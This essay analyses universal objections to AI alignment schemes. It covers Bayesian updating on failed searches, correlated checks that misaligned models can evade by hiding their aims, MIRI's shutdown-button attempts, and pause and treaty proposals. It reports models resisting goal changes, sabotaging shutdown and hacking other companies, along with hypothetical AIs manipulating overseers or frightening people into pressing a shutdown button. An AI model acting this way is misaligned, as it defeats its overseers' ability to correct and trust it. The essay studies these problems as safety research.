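P(solvable | E) = 0.6 × 1 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.6

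Similarly, the theorem that no program can check every other program for harm would still hold in a world full of safe AIs.

Objections like these can still justify a low initial estimate. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, argues for this in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023), using a point Kosoy credits to Yudkowsky. If a rocket's designers have overlooked something important, it is much more likely to make the rocket explode than to save fuel. When people aim at a narrow target, what they don't know mostly reduces their chance of hitting it. That may be a good reason not to start at 0.6. But researchers whose estimate already allows for unknown flaws learn nothing when someone mentions those flaws again and nobody has a reply.

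Lists of failures can mislead in the same way. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubted that alignment would save humanity, partly because of a DeepMind spreadsheet of alignment failures. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, replied that half the examples were older than training on human ratings, the technique they were supposed to discredit. Svarc suggested that a better argument might start from the variety of methods that have failed and infer that newer ones will probably fail too. Philosophers of science call this a pessimistic meta-induction and usually apply it to scientific theories, most of which have turned out to be false.

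A list of failures doesn't show how often projects fail, because people could fill a long spreadsheet with failures even if most projects went well. Svarc notes a similar limitation in another paper that Cappelen and colleagues cite. Many of that paper's examples were built to display a particular failure, and the paper warns that they reveal little about how often it happens in practice. To support the induction, someone would have to count the successes as well.

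### When the conclusion counts against the premises

Some universal objections are deductive arguments, so people who reject the conclusion have to reject a premise. With probabilities, one can work out how much each side should change its view.

Suppose you are 80% sure of an argument's premises and 60% sure that alignment is solvable, and had thought the two questions were unrelated. You had therefore given a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to both being true. Then someone proves that if the premises are true, alignment is unsolvable. The 0.48 has to go, and the remaining possibilities add up to 0.52:

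- premises true, alignment unsolvable: 0.32
- premises false, alignment solvable: 0.12
- premises false, alignment unsolvable: 0.08

After you divide by 0.52, your confidence in the premises is 0.62, down from 0.8, and your confidence that alignment is solvable is 0.23, down from 0.6. A proposer who rejects the premises only because the conclusion is unwelcome ignores the second drop.

A parity test is more powerful because it uses a conclusion that is almost certainly false. Suppose the same premises also imply that people can never work out what anyone else wants, and you are 99.9% sure that they can. By the same calculation, your confidence in the premises falls from 0.8 to about 0.004. If the test case is controversial, your confidence falls much less.

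The possibility of a faulty premise also limits how much any argument can prove. *One Man's Modus Ponens* gives an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who assumed that fewer than one in a billion billion possible beginnings of the universe would have allowed life. He said atheists can't think God's existence is that improbable, so they should admit that God is a more likely explanation than luck. William Flesch replied that the cosmologists were far more likely to have made a mistake. Similarly, suppose an argument implies that alignment has a one-in-a-million chance of being solvable, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is faulty. If you would otherwise give alignment a 60% chance, your estimate should be about 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, or 3%, which is 30,000 times the chance the argument implies.

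### How much each scheme depends on what the objection attacks

The ranking in the first example stayed the same because the failed search was equally likely whichever scheme worked, which is often not the case. Suppose scheme A relies on a human judge and scheme B hardly does, and the objection is that an AI could persuade any judge. If A works, the objection must have an answer, and a long search would probably have found it, whereas if B works, there may well be no answer. Let the chance of a failed search be 0.25 if A works, 0.8 if B works and 0.5 if some other scheme works. After the failed search, A has a probability of about 0.11 and B has 0.18, so their order is reversed even though the objection seemed to apply to every scheme.

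The table gives a rough judgement of how much each of five kinds of scheme depends on the assumption each objection attacks. "Limited optimization" means a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best few actions a person might take.

| Objection | Human ratings | Debate | Learning people's values | Limited optimization | Machine-checked proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smart AI could persuade its overseers | much | much | some | some | little |
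| Nobody can predict a smarter agent | some | some | much | little | little |
| Behaviour doesn't settle what people value | some | little | much | some | little |
| Proxies break under strong optimization | much | some | much | little | little |

Some of these entries depend on how developers use the scheme. Debate depends little on knowing people's values if the question is whether a bridge will stand, but more if the question is whether to build it. A quantilizer protects against flaws in its proxy only while its developers have modest goals. Machine-checked proofs do well in every row because they cover little of what people want from an AI.

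Learning people's values does badly because the AI is supposed to act on the values it learns. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute between MIRI and Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley over one such approach. It opens with a joke in which people program an AI to optimise their preferences instead of its own, and the AI decides to cover the universe with paperclips in their favourite colour.

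Schemes of the same kind can also differ in how much they depend on an assumption. Some versions of debate, and related schemes known as *factored cognition*, break a task into small steps and show each overseer very little. Kosoy agrees that this gives an AI fewer ways to manipulate an overseer, but thinks the remaining ones might be enough, or that the AI might attack the computer it runs on instead. Kosoy also doubts that people can divide general reasoning this way. Someone can check one line of a formal proof without reading the rest, but to follow a long informal argument they may first have to learn its vocabulary and way of thinking, which they can't do from one small piece. So making a scheme depend less on overseers resisting manipulation may make it depend on people being able to divide up reasoning.

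### Combining schemes that share a flaw

If every scheme has weaknesses, an obvious response is to use several at once. People often compare this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where something can get through the stack only if the holes line up. Cappelen and colleagues analyse humanity's defences against AI this way, and Svarc notes that they treat the problems facing each defence as structurally independent.

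Independence matters a great deal. Suppose developers have three ways to check a model, and each misses 10% of misaligned models. If the checks fail independently, all three miss only one misaligned model in a thousand. Now suppose that 5% of misaligned models are good enough at hiding their aims to pass any check of this kind. Each check still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the other models. Together the three checks miss

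0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

or about one in twenty. A hundred more checks with the same weakness could not reduce this below 0.05.

Developers who wrongly assume the checks are independent will also be far too confident in models that pass. Suppose 20% of new models are misaligned and aligned models always pass. A model that passes all three checks then has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being misaligned if the checks are independent, but about a 1 in 80 chance if they have the shared weakness.

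A commenter under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* describes Anthropic's plan as throwing "the kitchen sink" of its methods at its models and hoping that this is good enough. The commenter worries that Anthropic's methods for detecting misalignment rely substantially on the models being unable to hide it, and that this assumption is becoming less reliable. If so, the number of methods matters less than whether any of them would still work on a model that could hide its aims.

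The table of objections also helps in choosing which methods to combine. Human ratings and debate both depend heavily on people resisting persuasion, so combining them does little about an AI that can persuade anyone. Adding machine-checked proofs would do more, but only for the parts of the work that people can express as theorems.

### What one institute's failures are worth

MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility is probably the best-known failed search in alignment. Christiano considers it weak evidence that corrigibility is unworkable, and he adds in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that society as a whole has put very little effort into alignment, so people mostly don't know how hard it is. In other words, he thinks MIRI would probably have failed even if a formula existed. If its chance of failing in that case was 95%, someone who started out 50% confident that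 a formula exists should drop only to about 49%.

MIRI's case relies more on how the attempts failed than on how many there were. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes several of these attempts, which aimed for an AI that follows instructions until someone presses a button, then shuts down. Let U₁ be the AI's score for following instructions and U₂ its score for shutting down.

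1. A programmer could write code that replaces U₁ with U₂ when someone presses the button. But until then the AI cares only about U₁, so it has a reason to delete the code.
2. The AI could have a single score that equals U₁ if nobody presses the button and U₂ if somebody does. It would then keep the code. But if it expects 10 points from carrying on and 6 from shutting down, it will try to stop people from pressing.
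3. The programmer could rescale the scores so that the AI expects 10 points either way. This works until a setback reduces what it expects from carrying on to 7. It would then rather shut down, and may frighten someone into pressing the button.
4. The AI could act as if nobody will ever press the button. But if it makes sure that every setback leads to a press, it will conclude that setbacks can't happen either, so it again has a reason to frighten people.

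MIRI held workshops on the problem with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody had a really good idea. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this doesn't exhaust the possibilities, and that people have worked much harder on string theory. But they think that if there were a natural way for an AI to accept correction, a simple model would probably show some sign of it. They also think real-world complications won't make the problem easier.

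This is a reasonable but limited answer to Christiano. A group might easily fail to find a formula that exists, but it is more surprising if every repair gives the AI a new reason to interfere with the button. The answer is limited because the attempts all concerned the same kind of agent, one that maximises expected utility. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains that the difficulty arises for such agents in general. People want the AI to refuse to use any resources to get the button pressed or to keep it unpressed. An expected-utility maximiser will do that only if it values the two outcomes equally, and any small change in its prospects makes it prefer one of them.

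An agent with *incomplete preferences* might not have this problem. Someone may be unable to choose between becoming a teacher and a nurse, and still be unable to choose if the nursing job pays £100 more. If they had valued the two jobs exactly equally, the £100 would have settled it. An AI with preferences like these about the button might leave it alone even after a setback, though researchers still have to find a decision rule that keeps this property and leaves the AI useful.

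Suppose a workable design, if one exists, is equally likely to be an expected-utility maximiser or something else. A perfect search of the expected-utility maximisers would then have a 0.5 chance of missing it, so someone who began with a 0.5 probability that a workable design exists should not go below a third when the search fails. Twenty more failures with the same kind of agent would add no evidence. In the discussion under *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), one reader said a more convincing search would consist of about twenty papers, each of which weakens the assumptions in a different way, proves what is impossible and lists the ways around the proof.

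Another reader defended the narrower search by arguing that expected utility is the best available theory of rational agents. Others replied that people, companies and language models all routinely depart from it, and that the best available theory isn't necessarily a good one. The alternatives have also had little testing. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin on the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Max Harms, who works at MIRI, proposed training an AI to have corrigibility as its only goal, and said that essentially no experiments had followed up the idea.

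Experiments on trained models could provide evidence that doesn't depend on a theory of rational agents, but only if people accept results that count against their view as well as those that support it. A reader in the same discussion accused pessimists of failing to do this. When the model Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its goals in 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares pointed out that people had predicted this long before. According to the reader, later work found that equally capable models often didn't resist, yet pessimists treat such results as irrelevant because the models aren't superintelligent.

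The reader's other example was a set of tests by Palisade Research in which models sabotaged their own shutdown, apparently because their instructions had confused them. A Palisade researcher answered that confusion didn't explain everything, since some models still sabotaged shutdown after being told explicitly which instruction took priority. If the model may have recognised the test, as another reader pointed out, good behaviour in it should hardly change anyone's estimate either.

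## From objections to every scheme to not building superintelligence

If a serious objection applies to every alignment scheme, people can respond by not building the systems that would need aligning. Many who take such objections seriously now recommend this for superintelligence. They give two different arguments, which are easy to confuse because they have the same conclusion.

The *impossibility argument* is that no method of keeping a superintelligence safe can exist, so nobody should ever build one. The *not-yet argument* is that a method may exist, but people can't find it with present techniques in the time available, so they should stop trying to build superintelligence until they can.

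### Never, or not yet

Yampolskiy and Remmelt Ellen, another writer on AI safety, lean towards the impossibility argument. Yampolskiy complained in 2021 that nobody had shown, even in principle, that people could control an AI as capable as themselves. Ellen compares alignment to perpetual motion, which inventors pursued for centuries although it was impossible. Ellen also suggests that funders spend a few million dollars looking for a proof that AI control is impossible.

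Ellen's own argument, which draws on Forrest Landry's work, is about keeping an AI safe indefinitely. An AI's hardware and code affect their surroundings in countless small ways. The AI would have to detect and correct the harmful effects, but monitoring one component requires several others, which have side effects of their own. Some effects will escape correction, and those that help the machinery persist will tend to build up. Machines can tolerate conditions that would kill people, so Ellen expects the process to end in human extinction.

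This argument doesn't prove that control is impossible, because it would also rule out kinds of control that we know work. A thermostat keeps a room warm by measuring and correcting the temperature, without tracking every molecule of air. Ellen could reply that thermostats eventually break and that the argument is about the very long run. But over a long enough run, the argument also counts against a civilisation without AI, since factories and farms have side effects that nobody tracks either. The mathematical impossibility proofs don't help much, because they rule out a universal safety checker but not a safe system.

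Yudkowsky and Soares make the not-yet argument. The thesis of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which The Decoder quotes in full, is narrower than the title and covers only a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) states MIRI's position with the same limit and adds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe.

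| | Impossibility argument | Not-yet argument |
|---|---|---|
| What it recommends | a permanent ban | a halt until somebody solves alignment |
| What alignment research could achieve meanwhile | nothing, except to confirm that no method exists | a method that works |
| What should end the ban | nothing | good evidence that a method works |

Suppose the world stops trying to build superintelligence for twenty years so that researchers can work on alignment. If no method can exist, they will not find one, and the world will face the same choice afterward. People would have had twenty safer years, but that is a reason to keep the ban. A pause for research therefore makes sense only to someone who thinks the research might succeed, which includes people who are unsure whether alignment is possible.

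A permanent ban is also harder to sustain politically. If a ban has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has an 82% chance of lasting twenty years but only a 37% chance of lasting a century. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported on a bill proposed in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. A later Congress could repeal such a law, so in practice it might differ little from a conditional ban.

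### From item 4 to a draft treaty

MIRI did not always campaign for a halt. In a post dated 1 April 2022 and ostensibly written as a joke, it announced a new strategy of "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Two months later, in item 4 of the list on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky wrote that people can't decide not to build AGI, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He guessed that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. Even if all the powerful developers held back together, he argued, they would only postpone the deadline.

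By August 2025 MIRI's Aaron Scher was presenting a treaty to stop superintelligence (Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, argues that researchers need the time to learn how to build AI safely). The book's website carries MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which answers members of Congress who had asked what legislation would help. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the full plan:

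- The United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades.
- Nobody may train a new AI with more than 10^24 calculations. Training with 10^22 to 10^24 needs approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building.
- Governments restrict research that would lead towards superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect.

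The training limit is strict enough to outlaw new models the size of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train, though people could go on using existing models. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the opening article is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Signatories do not have to enforce the ban on other countries, but they must assist "reasonable measures" to do so, or at least not impede them.

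This is less of a reversal than it looks, because item 4 had an exception. Yudkowsky wrote that a joint halt would lift the deadline if progress in both hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth. The draft agreement is meant to achieve roughly that, by tracking chips and restricting research on algorithms. The biggest change is that MIRI now hopes to control chips by having inspectors count them, whereas Yudkowsky's stock example in 2022 was an aligned AI that destroyed them.

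Christiano had argued for something like this change at the time. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he said that preferring an AI takeover of the chip supply to ordinary policy work required extreme confidence about politics. A successful policy would be unusual by historical standards, but he thought it was much more likely than human survival was by Yudkowsky's estimate.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up America's lead and creating some risk of authoritarian abuse. It may also get harder to enforce, because better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips.

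### What would end the prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives the two conditions that must hold before anyone lifts it:

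1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
2. "strong public buy-in"

The statement's two conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient, so people can sign it whether they expect a solution in ten years or never. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a demand for a global ban, not a temporary pause. Another, Stuart Russell, said it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a request for adequate safety measures.

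Polls or votes could show public buy-in. In the Future of Life Institute's own poll, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but someone can want regulation and still want the race.

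Scientific consensus is harder to define, since the statement has no criteria for which scientists count or how many must agree. If consensus required a trial of a real superintelligence, no scheme could meet the condition, because on Yudkowsky's account the trial is the dangerous part. But scientists sometimes agree that something will be safe before anyone tries it. Before the Large Hadron Collider started in 2008, physicists agreed that it would not destroy the Earth, partly because cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years.

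Superintelligence has no such natural record, so the evidence would have to come from theory and from weaker systems. Suppose researchers could explain what large trained networks were doing and reliably find hidden goals that other teams had planted in them. Suppose too that the method kept working as the networks became more capable, and that prominent critics said it had answered their objections. A broad consensus could then form, though some people would still dissent. Someone who accepts the impossibility argument has to say that any such consensus would be mistaken.

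The prohibition might slow the collection of this evidence. One critic of MIRI's draft agreement objected that it would hold back safety research on the current kind of AI, and so would have no good way to end. MIRI wants to stop until somebody solves alignment, and Großmann objects that this treats alignment as something people can solve once and for all. If alignment needs continual upkeep, as Großmann thinks, the condition for ending the halt should be a standard that developers have to keep meeting. Airlines have to keep meeting safety standards, but they reached their present safety record partly by learning from crashes.

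### "Someone will defect"

Item 4 is also a universal objection, but to pauses rather than alignment schemes. Whatever the terms of a pause, somebody may break it, and the world will then get superintelligence from a less careful developer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also rejects a pause. He calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first, in a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026).

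If "someone will defect" showed that no agreement can restrain a dangerous technology, it would also have ruled out the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Governments opened the treaty for signature in 1968, and today nine countries have them. North Korea left the treaty and built a bomb, but the treaty was still worth having, even if it was only one of several reasons why so few countries built weapons.

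The critic can add that one superintelligence might end the world, whereas nine nuclear powers have not. This difference means that an AI treaty would have to work much better than the nuclear one. But a critic who thinks a company could build a superintelligence safely cannot also assume that any defector's superintelligence would kill everyone. That critic's worry has to be that the defector would be careless or would gain too much power.

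Advocates of a halt have two main answers to the objection that countries would cheat. The first is that cheating would be hard to hide, because advanced AI needs thousands of expensive chips that only a few companies can make. The second is that a country can gain by secretly building more weapons in an ordinary arms race, but would gain nothing by building superintelligence if it killed everyone, including its builders. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft agreement, compares the proposed coalition to past alliances between rivals who faced an urgent common threat.

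The second answer works only on governments that believe in the threat. A government that is 90% sure its engineers can control a superintelligence may think building one is worth the risk. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join as they come to understand the danger, so their reply to the coordination problem depends on winning the argument about alignment.

Christiano takes the coordination problem seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive. He says that not building powerful AI would require a kind of cooperation that has often failed even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. The response to COVID made him less confident that people would rise to the challenge. In December 2022, he guessed that worry about AI would delay its development by three to six months if the danger looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical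 bad case. Both delays are much shorter than the decades MIRI is asking for.

The objection also has more force against some agreements than others. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, describe four levels that Amodei has proposed, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
2. tests of new models before release
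3. a speed limit on AIs that improve themselves
4. a substantial limit on the overall pace of AI development, or even a pause

Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. Those treaties made a potential war less destructive but left each side able to deter the other. A country that falls slightly behind under such a limit loses much less than one that stops while a rival secretly continues.

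Amodei doubts that a pause can work but thinks people can find a way to align AI. Yudkowsky and Soares now hold the opposite view on both points. Each side should apply the same test to the objection it favors as to the one it rejects. Christiano complained in 2022 that Yudkowsky underestimated future researchers' ability to improve today's methods. Similarly, anyone who rules out every pause has to consider what future diplomats and inspectors might devise.

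### When a failed pause is worse than none

A pause can be a good idea even if it will probably fail, but not if it is almost certain to. Suppose "success" means that people eventually build a superintelligence and it is safe. Building now has a 0.2 chance of success. A pause that holds gives researchers time, and raises the chance to 0.6. A pause that fails lowers it to 0.1, because the careful developers have lost their lead to those who cheated. If p is the chance that the pause holds, pausing gives an overall chance of success of

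0.6p + 0.1(1 − p)

If the pause has a 40% chance of holding, this comes to 0.30, so pausing is better than building now. If the chance is 10%, it comes to 0.15, so pausing is worse. The two options are equal when the chance is 20%.

A country can improve these odds by planning for the pause to fail. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. The United States would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. If this plan kept the chance of success after a failed pause at 18% instead of 10%, pausing would be better whenever the pause had more than about a 5% chance of holding.

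How long a pause holds back AI development depends on who joins it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint halt by the United States and China without global enforcement might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. Supporters of a global pause disagree about whether companies should stop even if others don't. Scott Alexander has argued against focusing on SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). Zvi (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should probably stop, and should tell others to stop too. In the example above, a company that stops alone has little chance of holding back its rivals, but it might make a later agreement more likely to hold.

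If alignment is impossible, all three chances of success are zero, so the calculation gives no basis for choosing. The question would then be how long a ban could last.

### Winning support with a weaker argument

Some people who favour a halt worry about the arguments their own side uses. In an online exchange about counting arguments, one participant wanted to convince people not to build superintelligence, but objected to telling them that "you don't get what you want out of training". Like the counting argument that Belrose and Pope parodied, that claim would rule out things that plainly work, such as image recognition. The participant also thought it would convince few people.

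The participant's main example was a study of an AI trained to play a video game. The coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end, and the AI learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games fixed the problem, although countless strange rules would have fitted those games too. An opponent answered that most of the likely ways to do well in training still lead to behaviour nobody wants. Neither thought the example showed that superintelligence would be safe.

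The advice seems sound, because someone who sees that one argument would also rule out image recognition may stop listening to the others. It is also easy to apply. Scher and colleagues say they do not fully defend the claim that developers are failing to solve alignment. They argue instead that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since governments strictly regulate nuclear power and other industries to prevent accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people.

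A weaker premise is easier to defend, but it makes the case for a pause depend more on whether the pause would hold. Suppose building now has a 90% chance of success, a pause that holds raises it to 97%, and one that fails lowers it to 85%. Pausing is better only if its chance of holding is above 42%, about twice the figure in the earlier example.

### Slowing down, carrying on and preparing

In 2026 the leading companies moved towards slowing AI development without stopping it. That summer, AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and hacked other companies (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*). In September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity. Days later the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). *We Must Pace the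 Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should improve their models slowly enough for work on preventing risks to keep up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would still be rapid.

At the end of November Amodei said that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström had already compared Amodei's first proposal to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the only sensible thing was to stop. In his scathing response to the second essay, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changed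 the slower speed from 50 km/h to 85.

The case for continuing to build is stronger than this exchange suggests. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If his forecast is roughly right, many people would die during a long pause whom AI could have saved. In the first decision example, where the pause has a 40% chance of holding, building now would be better if success after a pause were worth less than two thirds as much as success today. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive might well value it that little if the pause lasted decades.

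Amodei's other main point, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect it and whether they will hold it back. This is a good answer to the claim that building superintelligence must end in disaster, but a weaker answer to the not-yet argument, since developers can also choose to wait. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He would need to say what evidence would convince him of that, just as the signatories of the October statement need to say what would satisfy them.

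Other measures can still help even if an objection defeats every alignment method and a country breaks its promise not to build superintelligence. Companies that make DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, hospitals and power stations can prepare to run without their computers, and governments can stockpile vaccines. These measures also help against misuse of AI, which neither an aligned model nor a treaty would entirely prevent. Großmann adds that even well-aligned AIs could do harm collectively, for example through competition, so societies will need stronger institutions in any case.

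Resilience measures such as DNA screening have limits against a superintelligence. In item 2 of his list, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory and persuades somebody to mix the proteins that come back. Screening might block that route, but Yudkowsky offers the route only as an example, and a superintelligence would look for others. Screening would help more against a weaker AI that had only one route, or against a terrorist using a chatbot.
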